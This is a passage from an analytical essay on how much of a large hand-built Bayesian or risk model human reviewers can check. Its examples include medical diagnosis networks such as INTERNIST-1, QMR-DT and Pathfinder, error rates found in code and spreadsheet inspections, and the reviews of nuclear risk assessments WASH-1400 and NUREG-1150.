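P(finding present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over the diseases that the patient has.

In an invented example, ten diseases can cause fever and the leak is 0.02. A patient has two of the diseases, which cause fever with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The probability of fever is 1 − 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 80%. The builder supplies one probability for each of the ten diseases and one leak, and doesn't have to estimate a number for any combination of diseases.

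*Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) gives this formula for every finding in QMR-DT. The whole network then needs one prior probability for each disease, one number for each link and one leak for each finding, which comes to 45,314 numbers using van Zadelhoff's counts.

Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, gives a case in which the independence assumption nearly holds. A ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) can inflame the lining of the abdomen because blood collects there, and appendicitis can inflame the same lining because irritating substances leak from the appendix. Neither process much affects the other. Heckerman also requires that a new disease never remove a finding the patient already has, so the rule cannot represent an illness that masks another's symptoms.

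The cellar network from the first section shows how badly noisy-OR can fail. The probability of a flood was 80% with both heavy rain and pump failure, and at most 2% otherwise. A builder who set the noisy-OR numbers to match the three lower figures would get only 2.9% for both together. The estimated probability of a flood in an average week would fall from 0.72% to 0.33%. The rule fails because the pump is there to stop rain from causing a flood, so a flood is far more likely with both causes than with either alone. Many engineered safeguards work like the pump, which makes noisy-OR a dangerous default for a safety model.

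QMR-DT depends on two more independence assumptions. One is that having a disease does not make any other disease more or less likely. Van Zadelhoff points out that this fails for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, which makes congestive heart failure more likely. INTERNIST-1 had recorded about 2,600 links of this general kind, but the conversion left them out, and QMR-DT has no arrows between diseases. As in the cellar network, the fault is missing arrows, so reading all 45,314 numbers would not reveal it.

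The other assumption is that findings are independent once the patient's diseases are known. Miller and colleagues had already seen a similar problem in INTERNIST-1. People with a raised level of one form of bilirubin in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine as well, but INTERNIST-1 counted the two findings as separate evidence. Suppose each finding is ten times as likely with a certain disease as without it. A network that treats the findings as independent multiplies the odds of that disease by 100, although the correct factor may be little more than 10.

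Even with these simplifications, exact answers were often impractical to compute. Jaakkola and Jordan looked at hard published cases, which had a median of 36 positive findings. They estimated that an exact method designed for this network would take an average of 50 years per case on late-1990s computers. Users therefore had to rely on approximations, and an auditor who had approved the network's contents would still have had to ask how far the approximate answers were from the exact ones.

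### CPCS and intermediate states

To avoid double counting, Miller and colleagues suggested placing intermediate states of the body between diseases and findings. If abnormal bilirubin metabolism is a separate variable, it can explain both test results and be counted only once. CPCS, a mid-1980s extension of INTERNIST-1, has such states. Its developers limited it to diseases of the liver and bile ducts because, according to *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013), they thought converting all of INTERNIST-1 to the richer form would be too much work.

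*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013) describes turning CPCS into a Bayesian network in the early 1990s. The network had 448 variables and 908 links, though other papers give lower counts, presumably for other versions. Diseases and intermediate states had four levels (absent, mild, moderate and severe), which required a more general rule called noisy-MAX. Under this rule, each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the effect takes the highest of these levels.

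By Pradhan and colleagues' formulas, a four-level variable with ten four-level causes needs 3 × 4¹⁰ numbers in a full table, or about 3.1 million. Noisy-MAX reduces this to 10 × 3 × 4, or 120.

A program generated the network from the existing knowledge base and converted its frequency scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, into probabilities. People had to assess only about 560 more numbers, which were leak probabilities and the prior probabilities of 74 predisposing factors. The builders then checked the network by hand and made many minor corrections. They removed variables that were artefacts of the conversion, made values consistent, and confirmed that the values of each variable were mutually exclusive. They mainly checked for consistency, and Pradhan and colleagues do not document an item-by-item review of whether the links and probabilities were medically correct.

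The team also wrote software, Netview, that shows one part of the network at a time and can extract that part for separate use. When Netview removes a disease, it adds that disease's influence to the leaks of the findings that remain. Provan proved that this leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged if the network is arranged in layers and has no arrows within a layer. Under that condition, someone can safely examine a part without the whole, as a local audit requires. But the proof only guarantees that the part agrees with the full network, so the part inherits any errors caused by arrows missing from that network.

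For diagnosis at least, the four levels may not have added enough to justify the extra auditing. *Experimental analysis of large belief networks for medical diagnosis* (1994) found that a yes-or-no version of a network derived from INTERNIST-1 diagnosed with similar accuracy, although Pradhan and colleagues considered yes-or-no variables too crude to represent how severe a disease is.

### Pathfinder

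Pathfinder covers a much narrower subject, diseases of the lymph nodes as a pathologist sees them under a microscope. Heckerman built it with colleagues and one medical expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. The fourth version has 63 diseases and 108 features. All the diseases are values of a single variable, so the model assumes that every patient has exactly one of them, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) notes. Heckerman defends this assumption by arguing that diseases that occur together almost always show up in different lymph nodes or different parts of a node.

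The third version had also assumed that the features were independent given the disease. To remove that assumption, Nathwani had to decide which of the 108 features affect one another. He and Heckerman tried to draw the whole network directly but failed. They succeeded by considering two similar diseases at a time. For each pair, Nathwani drew a small network of the features that help distinguish them, and software merged the small networks into a large one.

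They simplified the probabilities in a similar way, by sorting the diseases into groups for each feature. How much dead tissue a pathologist sees, for instance, depends on how aggressive the disease is, so equally aggressive diseases could share one set of probabilities. The network needed 74,854 numbers, but with this grouping Nathwani had to supply only 13,736. (bnlearn's copy of the network has 72,079 parameters.)

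Nathwani supplied the probabilities in 39 hours, or about ten seconds each, and the whole model took 82 hours to build before testing. The numbers were rough, because Heckerman reports that Nathwani could rarely reproduce a probability to more than one significant figure.

The book also documents a rare audit of a large network's independence assumptions. A theorem guaranteed that the merged network was valid, but only if no probability was zero, and Pathfinder has many zeros. So Nathwani spent more than eight hours reviewing many of the merged network's independence assumptions. He accepted them, and described the process as "quite painful". Heckerman concluded that this was not a good general solution, since an expert who finds it hard to draw a large network should not be expected to validate it afterwards. The audit was also incomplete, and the only person who did it had supplied the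 assumptions himself.

When Nathwani changed a probability from zero to a nonzero value, other tables needed numbers for a situation that had been impossible before. He and Heckerman watched for this but still made several mistakes.

### Parameter counts and human work

MUNIN, the network for nerve and muscle disorders, has an average of 77 parameters per variable. Pathfinder has about 660, partly because one of its variables has 63 possible values, each a different disease.

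The maintainer of bnlearn's collection checked that all the probability distributions in its networks, including MUNIN, sum to one, that no variable has only a single value, and that no link leads to a missing variable. A program can run these checks on all 80,592 of MUNIN's numbers, but it cannot check whether a probability is medically right. MUNIN has no documented item-by-item medical review. Van Zadelhoff counts it among the networks that have been used successfully for diagnosis, each limited to at most about a hundred diseases.

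DIABETES, a network for adjusting insulin doses, has 413 variables, 602 links and 429,409 parameters. Judging each parameter at Nathwani's speed would have taken about 1,200 hours. The work would have taken far less time if a program had calculated the tables from equations, which is a natural way to model blood sugar.

Suppose an equation with a few constants uses the current blood sugar level, the insulin dose and the food eaten to predict the blood sugar level an hour later. If the builder divides each of the four quantities into 20 ranges, the resulting probability table has 20³ × 19, or 152,000, independent numbers. Instead of checking each number, an auditor would check the equation, its constants, the assumed spread around each prediction and the width of the ranges, although an error in one constant could make the whole table wrong.

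In Pathfinder, the shares of six types of cell have to be able to add up to 100%. Heckerman represented this constraint with a table of thousands of rows. A single rule sets each row's value to 1 if its ranges allow a total of 100% and to 0 otherwise. Anyone can check that rule in a minute. The 13,736 numbers that came from Nathwani's judgement follow no such rule, so someone would have to check each one.

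### How the models did on patients' cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on hard cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The program received only the findings that had been available to the case discussant, the specialist who analysed each case for the journal. The team did not change the knowledge base during the test. Across 19 cases, the program had to find 43 major diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed or doctors had universally agreed on.

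| Major diagnoses | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program performed almost as well as the hospital's own doctors but clearly worse than the discussants, and Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

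Miller and colleagues considered 42 difficult cases and dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each. This was reasonable for a test of diagnostic skill, but the program would have missed at least one diagnosis in every case they dropped. After 15 person-years of work, the broadest medical model of its time therefore lacked a major diagnosis in more than half of these difficult cases. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, the chance that it includes all the diagnoses of a patient who has three is only 42%.

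After the test scored the program's outputs, the team examined the profile contents behind the failures. Some findings were missing and some scores were incorrect, even though the profiles had been through Myers's seminars. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, the program treated low blood potassium as a result of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, when low potassium in fact helps to bring the disorder on. The profiles mixed the causes of a disease with its effects, a fault that an auditor could have found without any test cases by checking the direction of each causal link.

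In 1991, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues published an evaluation of QMR-DT's diagnostic performance, which again concerned outputs. The builders also discussed in print whether the independence assumptions were medically valid. Jaakkola and Jordan later compared two ways of approximating the network's own answers, but their test did not check whether those answers were correct.

Heckerman's evaluation of Pathfinder used 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A less specialised pathologist entered the features she saw. Nathwani then looked at the probabilities from Pathfinder's third and fourth versions, in random order and without knowing which was which, and rated from 0 to 10 how accurately each set reflected his beliefs. The fourth version averaged 8.94 and the third 7.99, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

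Heckerman also calculated the harm from choosing a diagnosis using each version's probabilities. The average loss was equivalent to a 340-in-a-million chance of death with the third version and 16 in a million with the fourth. The third version led to the best diagnosis in 47 of the 53 cases and the fourth in 50, so a few serious errors produced nearly all of the difference in average loss, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

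Both comparisons used Nathwani's own opinion of the listed features as the standard. The results therefore show that the network reproduced the judgement of the man who had supplied its numbers, which is a much weaker result than agreement with the patients' true diseases. Heckerman had good reason to use this standard, because the less specialised pathologist misread or overlooked some features. In a separate study that used the true disease as the standard, such errors were large enough to hide any difference between the two versions. Van Zadelhoff reports that a later evaluation found the fourth version at least as accurate as the expert who had helped design it.

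Heckerman traced the cases with large differences back to the contents of the versions. In five of the 12 cases where the fourth version did much better, Nathwani had given better probabilities because he could consider one feature at a time in the light of another. In one of the three cases where it did much worse, the cause was an inconsistency of the kind Nathwani and Heckerman had tried to avoid.

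An earlier test had exposed a more worrying error. Nathwani had said that a certain cluster of cells never occurs in most of the diseases. His own review did not catch the mistake, but while evaluating the system on real cases he saw small numbers of these clusters where he did not expect them. The error was serious because no amount of other evidence can raise a probability that a model sets to zero.

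### Labour, upkeep and the end of the projects

By Miller's account, building and maintaining the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by 2010. Maintenance was almost a daily task. The team tested each new profile on an artificial textbook case and then on harder real ones, and collected about 2,000 test cases over two decades. When the program got a well-documented case wrong, Myers looked for a gap in the knowledge base, but he changed an entry only if the literature supported the change. This rule kept the team from adjusting entries just to improve the test results.

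Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1 to 3% a year. At that rate, QMR-DT's 40,740 links would need roughly 400 to 1,200 changes a year, so even a perfect full audit would soon be out of date. Giuse and colleagues studied these revisions and found that the most common were new entries and changes to frequencies, mostly in response to new medical literature. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms.

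The most ambitious extension failed for lack of labour. After the 1982 test, Pople began work on CADUCEUS, a successor meant to represent how an illness develops over time, where in the body it is and how severe it is. Myers gave up on its knowledge base, saying that he had already spent a person-decade on INTERNIST-1 and did not have another "person-century" of work left in him. The team knew what its model left out and had an idea of how to include it, but writing it all down would have taken more work than they could do.

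Simpler tools also replaced the full diagnostic program. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base and built QMR around it, a set of tools that could answer narrower questions within seconds or minutes, such as which diseases best fit a few findings. Van Zadelhoff argues that Pathfinder failed to spread because of legal liability for wrong diagnoses, a poor fit with how doctors work and its narrow subject. Neither project ended because an audit had found the model unsound.

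People still build such models by hand, alongside newer ones fitted to data. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* describes a collection of more than 2,000 diseases with estimated probabilities. *Experience in Developing an FHIR Medical Data Management Platform* describes Bayesian models for 128 diagnoses, each of which went into use only after two experts agreed on it. This rule for human review is clearer than any the older networks had, but it applies to each model separately, so it does not cover how diseases interact.

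Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is far broader than any of these and is generally regarded as the largest hand-written knowledge base. Its developers set out to record common sense, such as the fact that people who have died stay dead, as statements in formal logic. Cyc shows that people can write down an enormous amount of general knowledge. But its statements seldom carry probabilities, so a verifier could learn from it that a pump needs electricity, but not how often a storm cuts the supply.

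## How much of a model people can check

One person could check every number in MUNIN, the network for nerve and muscle disorders, in about three and a half years. Judging by error rates in similar work, hundreds of mistakes would remain. Checking the links that MUNIN leaves out would take several times as long as checking the numbers. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly or how well people audit a large Bayesian network, so these estimates use rates from interviews in which experts supply probabilities and from inspections of program code and spreadsheets.

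### Minutes per number

Nathwani supplied Pathfinder's probabilities at about ten seconds each, but other experts have found the task much harder. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes work with two oncologists on a model for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers tried standard methods, on and off, for more than a year without success. One method asked the oncologists to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of features, but they could hardly do this because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The researchers then wrote each question in plain words beside a scale marked with both percentages and phrases such as "improbable". This way, the oncologists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds.

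However, each two-hour interview took about ten hours to prepare. Including both oncologists' time, each interview took about 14 hours of work for 300 to 400 numbers, or two to three minutes per number. The answers were also rough, with most rounded to the nearest 5%. The part of the model they completed, with 40 variables and about a thousand numbers, gave the recorded stage of the cancer for 94 of 155 patients (61%).

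The oncologists spent roughly 70 to 100 hours settling the structure of a diagram with just over 70 variables, in two-hour meetings with the team every two or three weeks for two years. The thousand numbers took only about eight hours. Neil, Fenton and Nielson (2000), in *Building large-scale Bayesian networks*, argue that experts cannot give meaningful probabilities until the structure is right. They also call it infeasible to get very large probability tables from experts, although they cite a good experience with Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network.

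The best-known rates for careful checking, as opposed to supplying numbers, come from IBM. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a formal procedure for a team of about four. Each member first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. The team then meets, and one member paraphrases the code aloud while the others look for errors, at about 150 lines an hour. The whole process, including repairs, takes 90 to 100 person-hours, evidently per thousand lines, or between five and six person-minutes a line. Fagan limited teams to two meetings a day, each of at most two hours, because they found fewer errors as they tired. Teams inspected ordinary business programs four to six times faster.

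Five minutes per number is therefore a reasonable assumption for an audit. At that rate, checking MUNIN's 80,592 parameters would take about 6,700 hours, or 3.4 years at 2,000 hours a year. In five minutes, an expert could compare a number with what they already know, but could not go back to the evidence. INTERNIST-1's contributors spent two to four weeks on each profile, or one to two hours on each finding. Checking MUNIN that thoroughly would take roughly 40 to 75 person-years.

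Even the quick check soon becomes impractical with full probability tables. A four-level variable with ten four-level causes needs about 3.1 million numbers. A network with 43 such variables would need about 135 million, which would take about 5,600 person-years to check. With the noisy-MAX rule, the same 43 variables need 5,160 numbers, which one person could check in about 430 hours. The auditor would also have to judge whether noisy-MAX holds for each variable.

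### Errors that reviewers miss

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people make errors in 1 to 5% of simple but nontrivial mental tasks, such as writing a formula or a line of code. In 14 laboratory experiments, people who built spreadsheets alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes an experiment in which sixty students searched a spreadsheet for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyses how well programmers reviewed their own work. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) collects results from other experiments.

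| Who checked what | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Single inspectors, program code (Panko, 2016) | 20–40% |
| Individuals, then teams of three, program code (Panko, 2007) | 23%, then 44% |
| Programmers, their own code, at 200 lines an hour or less (Kemerer and Paulk) | more than half |
| Individuals, spreadsheets, average of nine experiments (Panko, 2016) | 60% |
| Students alone, then in groups of three, one spreadsheet (Panko, 1999) | 63%, then 83% |
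| Formal team inspections of design and code, two projects (Fagan) | about 67% and 82% |

People find more errors when they check slowly. In one set of inspections that Panko cites, people who read 50 lines an hour found errors in 1.6% of lines, while those who read 200 an hour found them in 0.6%. In another study he cites, experienced spreadsheet users searched faster than beginners but found no more errors.

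Suppose that 1% of MUNIN's entries are wrong, the low end of Panko's range, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Review would then reduce the number of errors from about 806 to about 320. A local audit does better only because it covers fewer numbers. If an answer depends on 20 numbers, then under the same assumptions there is an 8% chance that at least one of them is still wrong after review.

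A second and third review would help, but less than one might expect, because different people tend to miss the same errors. Panko's students each caught 63% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, at least one member of a group of three would have caught 95%. The groups reported 83%, so they missed more than three times as many errors as they would have with independent misses. When they met, they only pooled the errors that members had found alone.

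Some errors are very hard to see. In a study of experienced spreadsheet developers that Panko cites, three of the 14 errors were found by fewer than 10% of the developers. In a hypothetical example for MUNIN, a fifth of the 806 errors are hard to see and have a 10% chance of detection in each review, while the rest have a 72.5% chance, so the average is still 60%. After three reviews, about 130 errors would remain, nine in ten of them hard to see, compared with 52 if every error had a 60% chance of detection.

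These rates may not carry over exactly to networks. A spreadsheet formula is usually either right or wrong, but two competent doctors can disagree about a probability without either being clearly mistaken. Researchers also measured the experimental detection rates using errors they had planted. Powell (2008) points out that an auditor of a working spreadsheet doesn't know how many errors it contains, and so can't directly calculate what share they found.

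### Omissions and interactions

When something has been left out of a model, reviewers have no entry to check. Panko reports that omissions made up 31% of the errors in one spreadsheet experiment, and that people rarely detect omissions, especially if they have misunderstood the situation. In one of Fagan's projects, an insurance company's program, most of the logic errors were also things missing from the design.

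An auditor also has to judge whether the missing arrows should be missing. A model with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that an arrow could join. MUNIN's 1,041 variables form 541,320 pairs, of which only 1,397 have arrows. At five minutes each, the other 539,923 pairs would take about 22 person-years to check, compared with 3.4 person-years for all the model's numbers.

Checking pairs of variables does not cover every interaction. The noisy-OR failure in the cellar example, for instance, involved three variables. MUNIN has about 187 million sets of three, and checking them all would take about 7,800 person-years.

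An expert can dismiss thousands of pairs on such a list at once, for instance by judging that two groups of muscles have no direct influence on each other, so no sensible auditor would check every pair individually. Most of the work then goes into deciding which groups are safe to dismiss. But even a complete list would include only variables already in the model, so it would leave out the power cut that floods the cellar.

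The same calculation applies to Scientist AI's explanation traces. A trace with 20 statements has 190 pairs, so a reader who takes under two hours to check the statements would need another 16 hours to check how they interact.

### When wrong numbers don't matter

The main reason for optimism is that many wrong numbers hardly change a network's answers. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues tested this with CPCS in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996). They extracted three parts of the network, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and added random noise to the probabilities.

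They converted each probability p to log-odds, this time with logarithms to base 10, added a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and converted the result back:

log₁₀[p′ / (1 − p′)] = log₁₀[p / (1 − p)] + noise

With σ = 1, about a third of the probabilities have their odds multiplied or divided by more than ten. A probability of 80% could easily become 29% or 98%. Henrion and colleagues used σ values of 1, 2 and 3, and added noise separately to the links, the leaks and the prior probabilities. Ten random versions of each combination, plus the three originals, gave them 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times on simulated patients.

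They scored each network by the average probability it gave to the truth about each disease, whether present or absent. The scores fell as noise increased, but surprisingly little for such large errors. Noise in the links did the most damage. It had no detectable effect on how well the networks ruled out absent diseases, but it made them worse at recognising present ones, which in a safety model would mean overlooking hazards.

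Henrion and colleagues concluded that getting the diseases, findings and relationships right matters more than getting precise numbers. If so, auditors could spend less time on the numbers, but they would have to spend more on the structure, which is harder to check completely. Henrion and colleagues also cautioned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis. Their networks relied on noisy-OR links, and the noise they added to the numbers was random, so they did not test the effect of experts' systematic biases.

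Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, criticised the use of the average probability of the true diagnosis. They repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a 70-variable network for liver disease, using real patients' records. The average again held up, and even rose with more noise, but in individual cases the noise changed which disease the network ranked first.

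So they counted correct diagnoses instead. They used Hepar II, with 699 patient records, and seven smaller medical models that software had learned from public data. For each patient, they set the model's numbers from all the other records, added noise, and tested the model on that patient. Noise made little difference until σ reached about 0.2, which typically turns 10% into between 7% and 15%. Larger noise clearly reduced accuracy in all eight models. It did least harm when it made the probabilities overconfident, pushing them towards 0 or 1, and most when it made them underconfident.

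Judging by the two studies, small random errors in the numbers probably do little harm to diagnosis if the structure is right. Oniśko and Druzdzel, like Henrion and colleagues, treated the original structure as correct, so neither noise experiment tested the effect of a missing arrow.

### Rare and severe outcomes

It is hard to see how this tolerance could carry over to rare disasters. Suppose that an accident really happens once in 1,000 operations. One model gives its probability correctly, and another gives one in 100,000. Both make "no accident" the most likely outcome every time, so both are right in 99.9% of cases. On Henrion and colleagues' score, the bad model even does slightly better:

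- correct model: 0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.9980
- model that understates the risk: 0.999 × 0.99999 + 0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.9990

If the safety specification allows a risk of at most one in 10,000, the bad model would wrongly let the operation go ahead. Its error is a form of overconfidence, which was the kind of error that least harmed diagnostic accuracy in Oniśko and Druzdzel's experiments. Diagnosis mostly requires ranking the right disease first, but a safety guarantee requires the small probability itself to be about right.

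Symmetric noise affects rare events differently. With σ = 1, a probability of one in a million becomes about 14 in a million on average, because a few very large increases outweigh all the decreases. But half of the altered probabilities are still too low, and an auditor with only one model cannot average over many.

A bias shared by many estimates distorts a model's result more than random errors do. Suppose five independent safeguards must all fail before an accident happens, and an expert puts each failure probability at half its true value. The model then gives 1/32 of the true accident risk. If some estimates had been too high and others too low, the errors would have partly cancelled out.

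Experts may also be unable to give the numbers such a model needs. The oncologists in van der Gaag's study never seemed to want to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and the scale they used had hardly any room to mark such values. Rounding to the nearest 5% matters little when estimating the stage of a tumour, but it turns a risk of one in 10,000 into zero.

Auditors can choose which numbers to check by using sensitivity analysis, which varies each number over its plausible range and records how much the answer changes. For a safety question, they would have to measure the change in the probability of the disaster, since a number that never changes the leading diagnosis might still change that probability a hundredfold. If only 5% of MUNIN's numbers mattered to a question, checking those would take about 340 hours. But sensitivity analysis varies only the numbers already in the model,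 so it cannot find a missing arrow.

### Noticing a transparent model's mistakes

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that seeing inside a model helps people find its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw how the formula weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions. Both groups saw the same predictions for the apartments being compared.

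The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not, and the second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. People who saw a formula with only two features were better at predicting its output, but this did not help them notice when the output was unreasonable.

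The third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula, found no such difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Participants who saw the formula did worse again without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared with it.

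No independent replication of the 2018 experiments appears to have been published. *Comparables XAI* (2026) studied how people use explanations of house-price predictions and found that some less technical participants struggled to understand the factors in a linear formula, but it did not repeat those experiments. The 2018 participants were members of the public making quick estimates, so specialists auditing a safety model might do better.

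The results matter most for local audits, in which someone reads an explanation while deciding whether to accept an answer. People could write down their own estimate before they read a Scientist AI trace, as participants did in the third experiment. Warnings about unusual cases would also help, but the system would first have to recognise those cases.

Transparency did help the researchers, who could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartments that fooled the participants. The researchers were looking for cases where the formula would fail, as an auditor would, while the participants were only trying to price the next apartment.

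## Nuclear and space-flight risk models under formal review

Outside specialists have reviewed nuclear risk models since the 1970s and now do so under written standards. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to have the kind of oversight found in such safety-critical industries. If human review can make a large probabilistic model reliable enough to support a guarantee, nuclear power is the most likely place to find the evidence.

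### Event trees, fault trees and shared causes

A probabilistic risk assessment combines event sequences and component failures to estimate how often accidents happen. It starts from initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path ends either safely or in damage to the reactor's core.

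A fault tree shows how one of those safety systems could fail. It works backwards from a failure such as "no emergency cooling water", through AND and OR gates, to basic events, which are individual failures such as a pump that doesn't start or an operator who misses a step. Each basic event has a probability. Software then lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that would damage the core.

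Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years, and either of two backup pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the core suffers damage once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, which disable every pump at once, such as when a maintenance crew sets them all up wrongly. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each pump has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The probability that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, nearly 11 times the earlier figure. With three pumps, the gap is even larger.

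| Backup pumps | Core damage if failures are independent | Core damage with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | once in 100,000 years | once in about 9,300 years |
| Three | once in 10 million years | once in about 10,000 years |

The third pump hardly helps if the pumps can fail from a shared cause, but an analyst who assumes they fail independently would conclude that it makes the reactor a hundred times safer. As in the cellar network, the model is missing a dependency, and checking each pump's 1% failure rate would not reveal the error.

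### WASH-1400 and the Lewis committee

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first risk assessment of this kind for commercial reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer agreed to the idea but wondered whether they dared attempt it before they really knew how. The study team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, give or take a factor of five.

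In 1977, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the study conscientious and honest and judged its general method sound. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five, and they described the error bounds as "greatly understated".

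They also called the report "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to go from the main text to one appendix after another. Every reviewer they knew of had struggled to trace a line of reasoning through it. The model was explicit, with its trees and numbers on paper, but outsiders could hardly check it.

When the committee could follow a calculation, it often found mistakes. The study team had said that radioactive strontium seeping through groundwater into a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own figures and got ten times the permitted concentration. In the earthquake analysis, the team had left out a factor for the number of pairs of safety systems that could fail together. The team had also "smoothed" some results by adding 10% of the probability in each neighbouring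 category. The reviewers called this "plain wrong", although it slightly raised the estimated risk.

The treatment of common causes was a more serious weakness. When the team did not know how strongly two failures were linked, they sometimes calculated the probability of both failures under full independence and under full dependence, then took the square root of the product. For the two pumps above, these probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.01, and the method gives 0.001. This is close to the right answer for this example, but the method would give the same result if the pumps shared no cause at all. Lewis and colleagues called the method incorrect for earthquakes, which stress the entire plant at once.

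The study team had defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which observed failure rates were within a factor of four of the predictions. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depend on a single component with a known rate. The chart therefore gave little evidence about how well fault trees predict the failure of a whole reactor.

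Peer review before publication had not worked well either. Few organisations had the resources to review a study of this size, much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, and the time between the draft and the final version was short. One company told the committee that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and 34 remained in the final report. The committee's own review was not a full audit. For example, none of its members was an expert on human error, and they did not independently verify the study team's claim that the omitted accident sequences added little risk.

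In January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement on the review. In a passage that the campaign group WISE International quotes, the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the estimates were most likely pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

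Two months after Hendrie's letter, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The study had therefore given a useful warning, even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable.

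### NUREG-1150

The NRC's next major assessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), covered five plants. It included accidents that start inside the plant for all five, but accidents with external causes for only two.

Lewis and colleagues complained that readers of WASH-1400 often couldn't tell whether a number came from data, a model or someone's judgement. For NUREG-1150, analysts developed a formal process for obtaining and recording expert judgements, so an auditor could at least see which numbers were opinions. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes this process as one of the project's major contributions.

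Reviewers also had much more time. The NRC published a first draft of NUREG-1150 in 1987 and put it through three independent peer reviews. After a second draft in 1989, it set up a special committee under Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis committee. *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* lists the members' institutions, which included a German safety institute and the Swedish nuclear regulator. The American Nuclear Society did its own review. Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, explains that the NRC devoted a whole volume to the comments on both drafts and its replies.

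The NRC asked the special committee whether the methods, safety insights and conclusions were appropriate and reflected current knowledge. That is a narrower task than checking every entry in the five plant models, and there appears to be no documented check of that kind.

None of the five plants has had a core-damage accident in roughly 150 combined reactor-years of operation since 1990, but this is a weak test of the risk models. If each plant had a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 1.5%.

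### Peer review of a modern plant model

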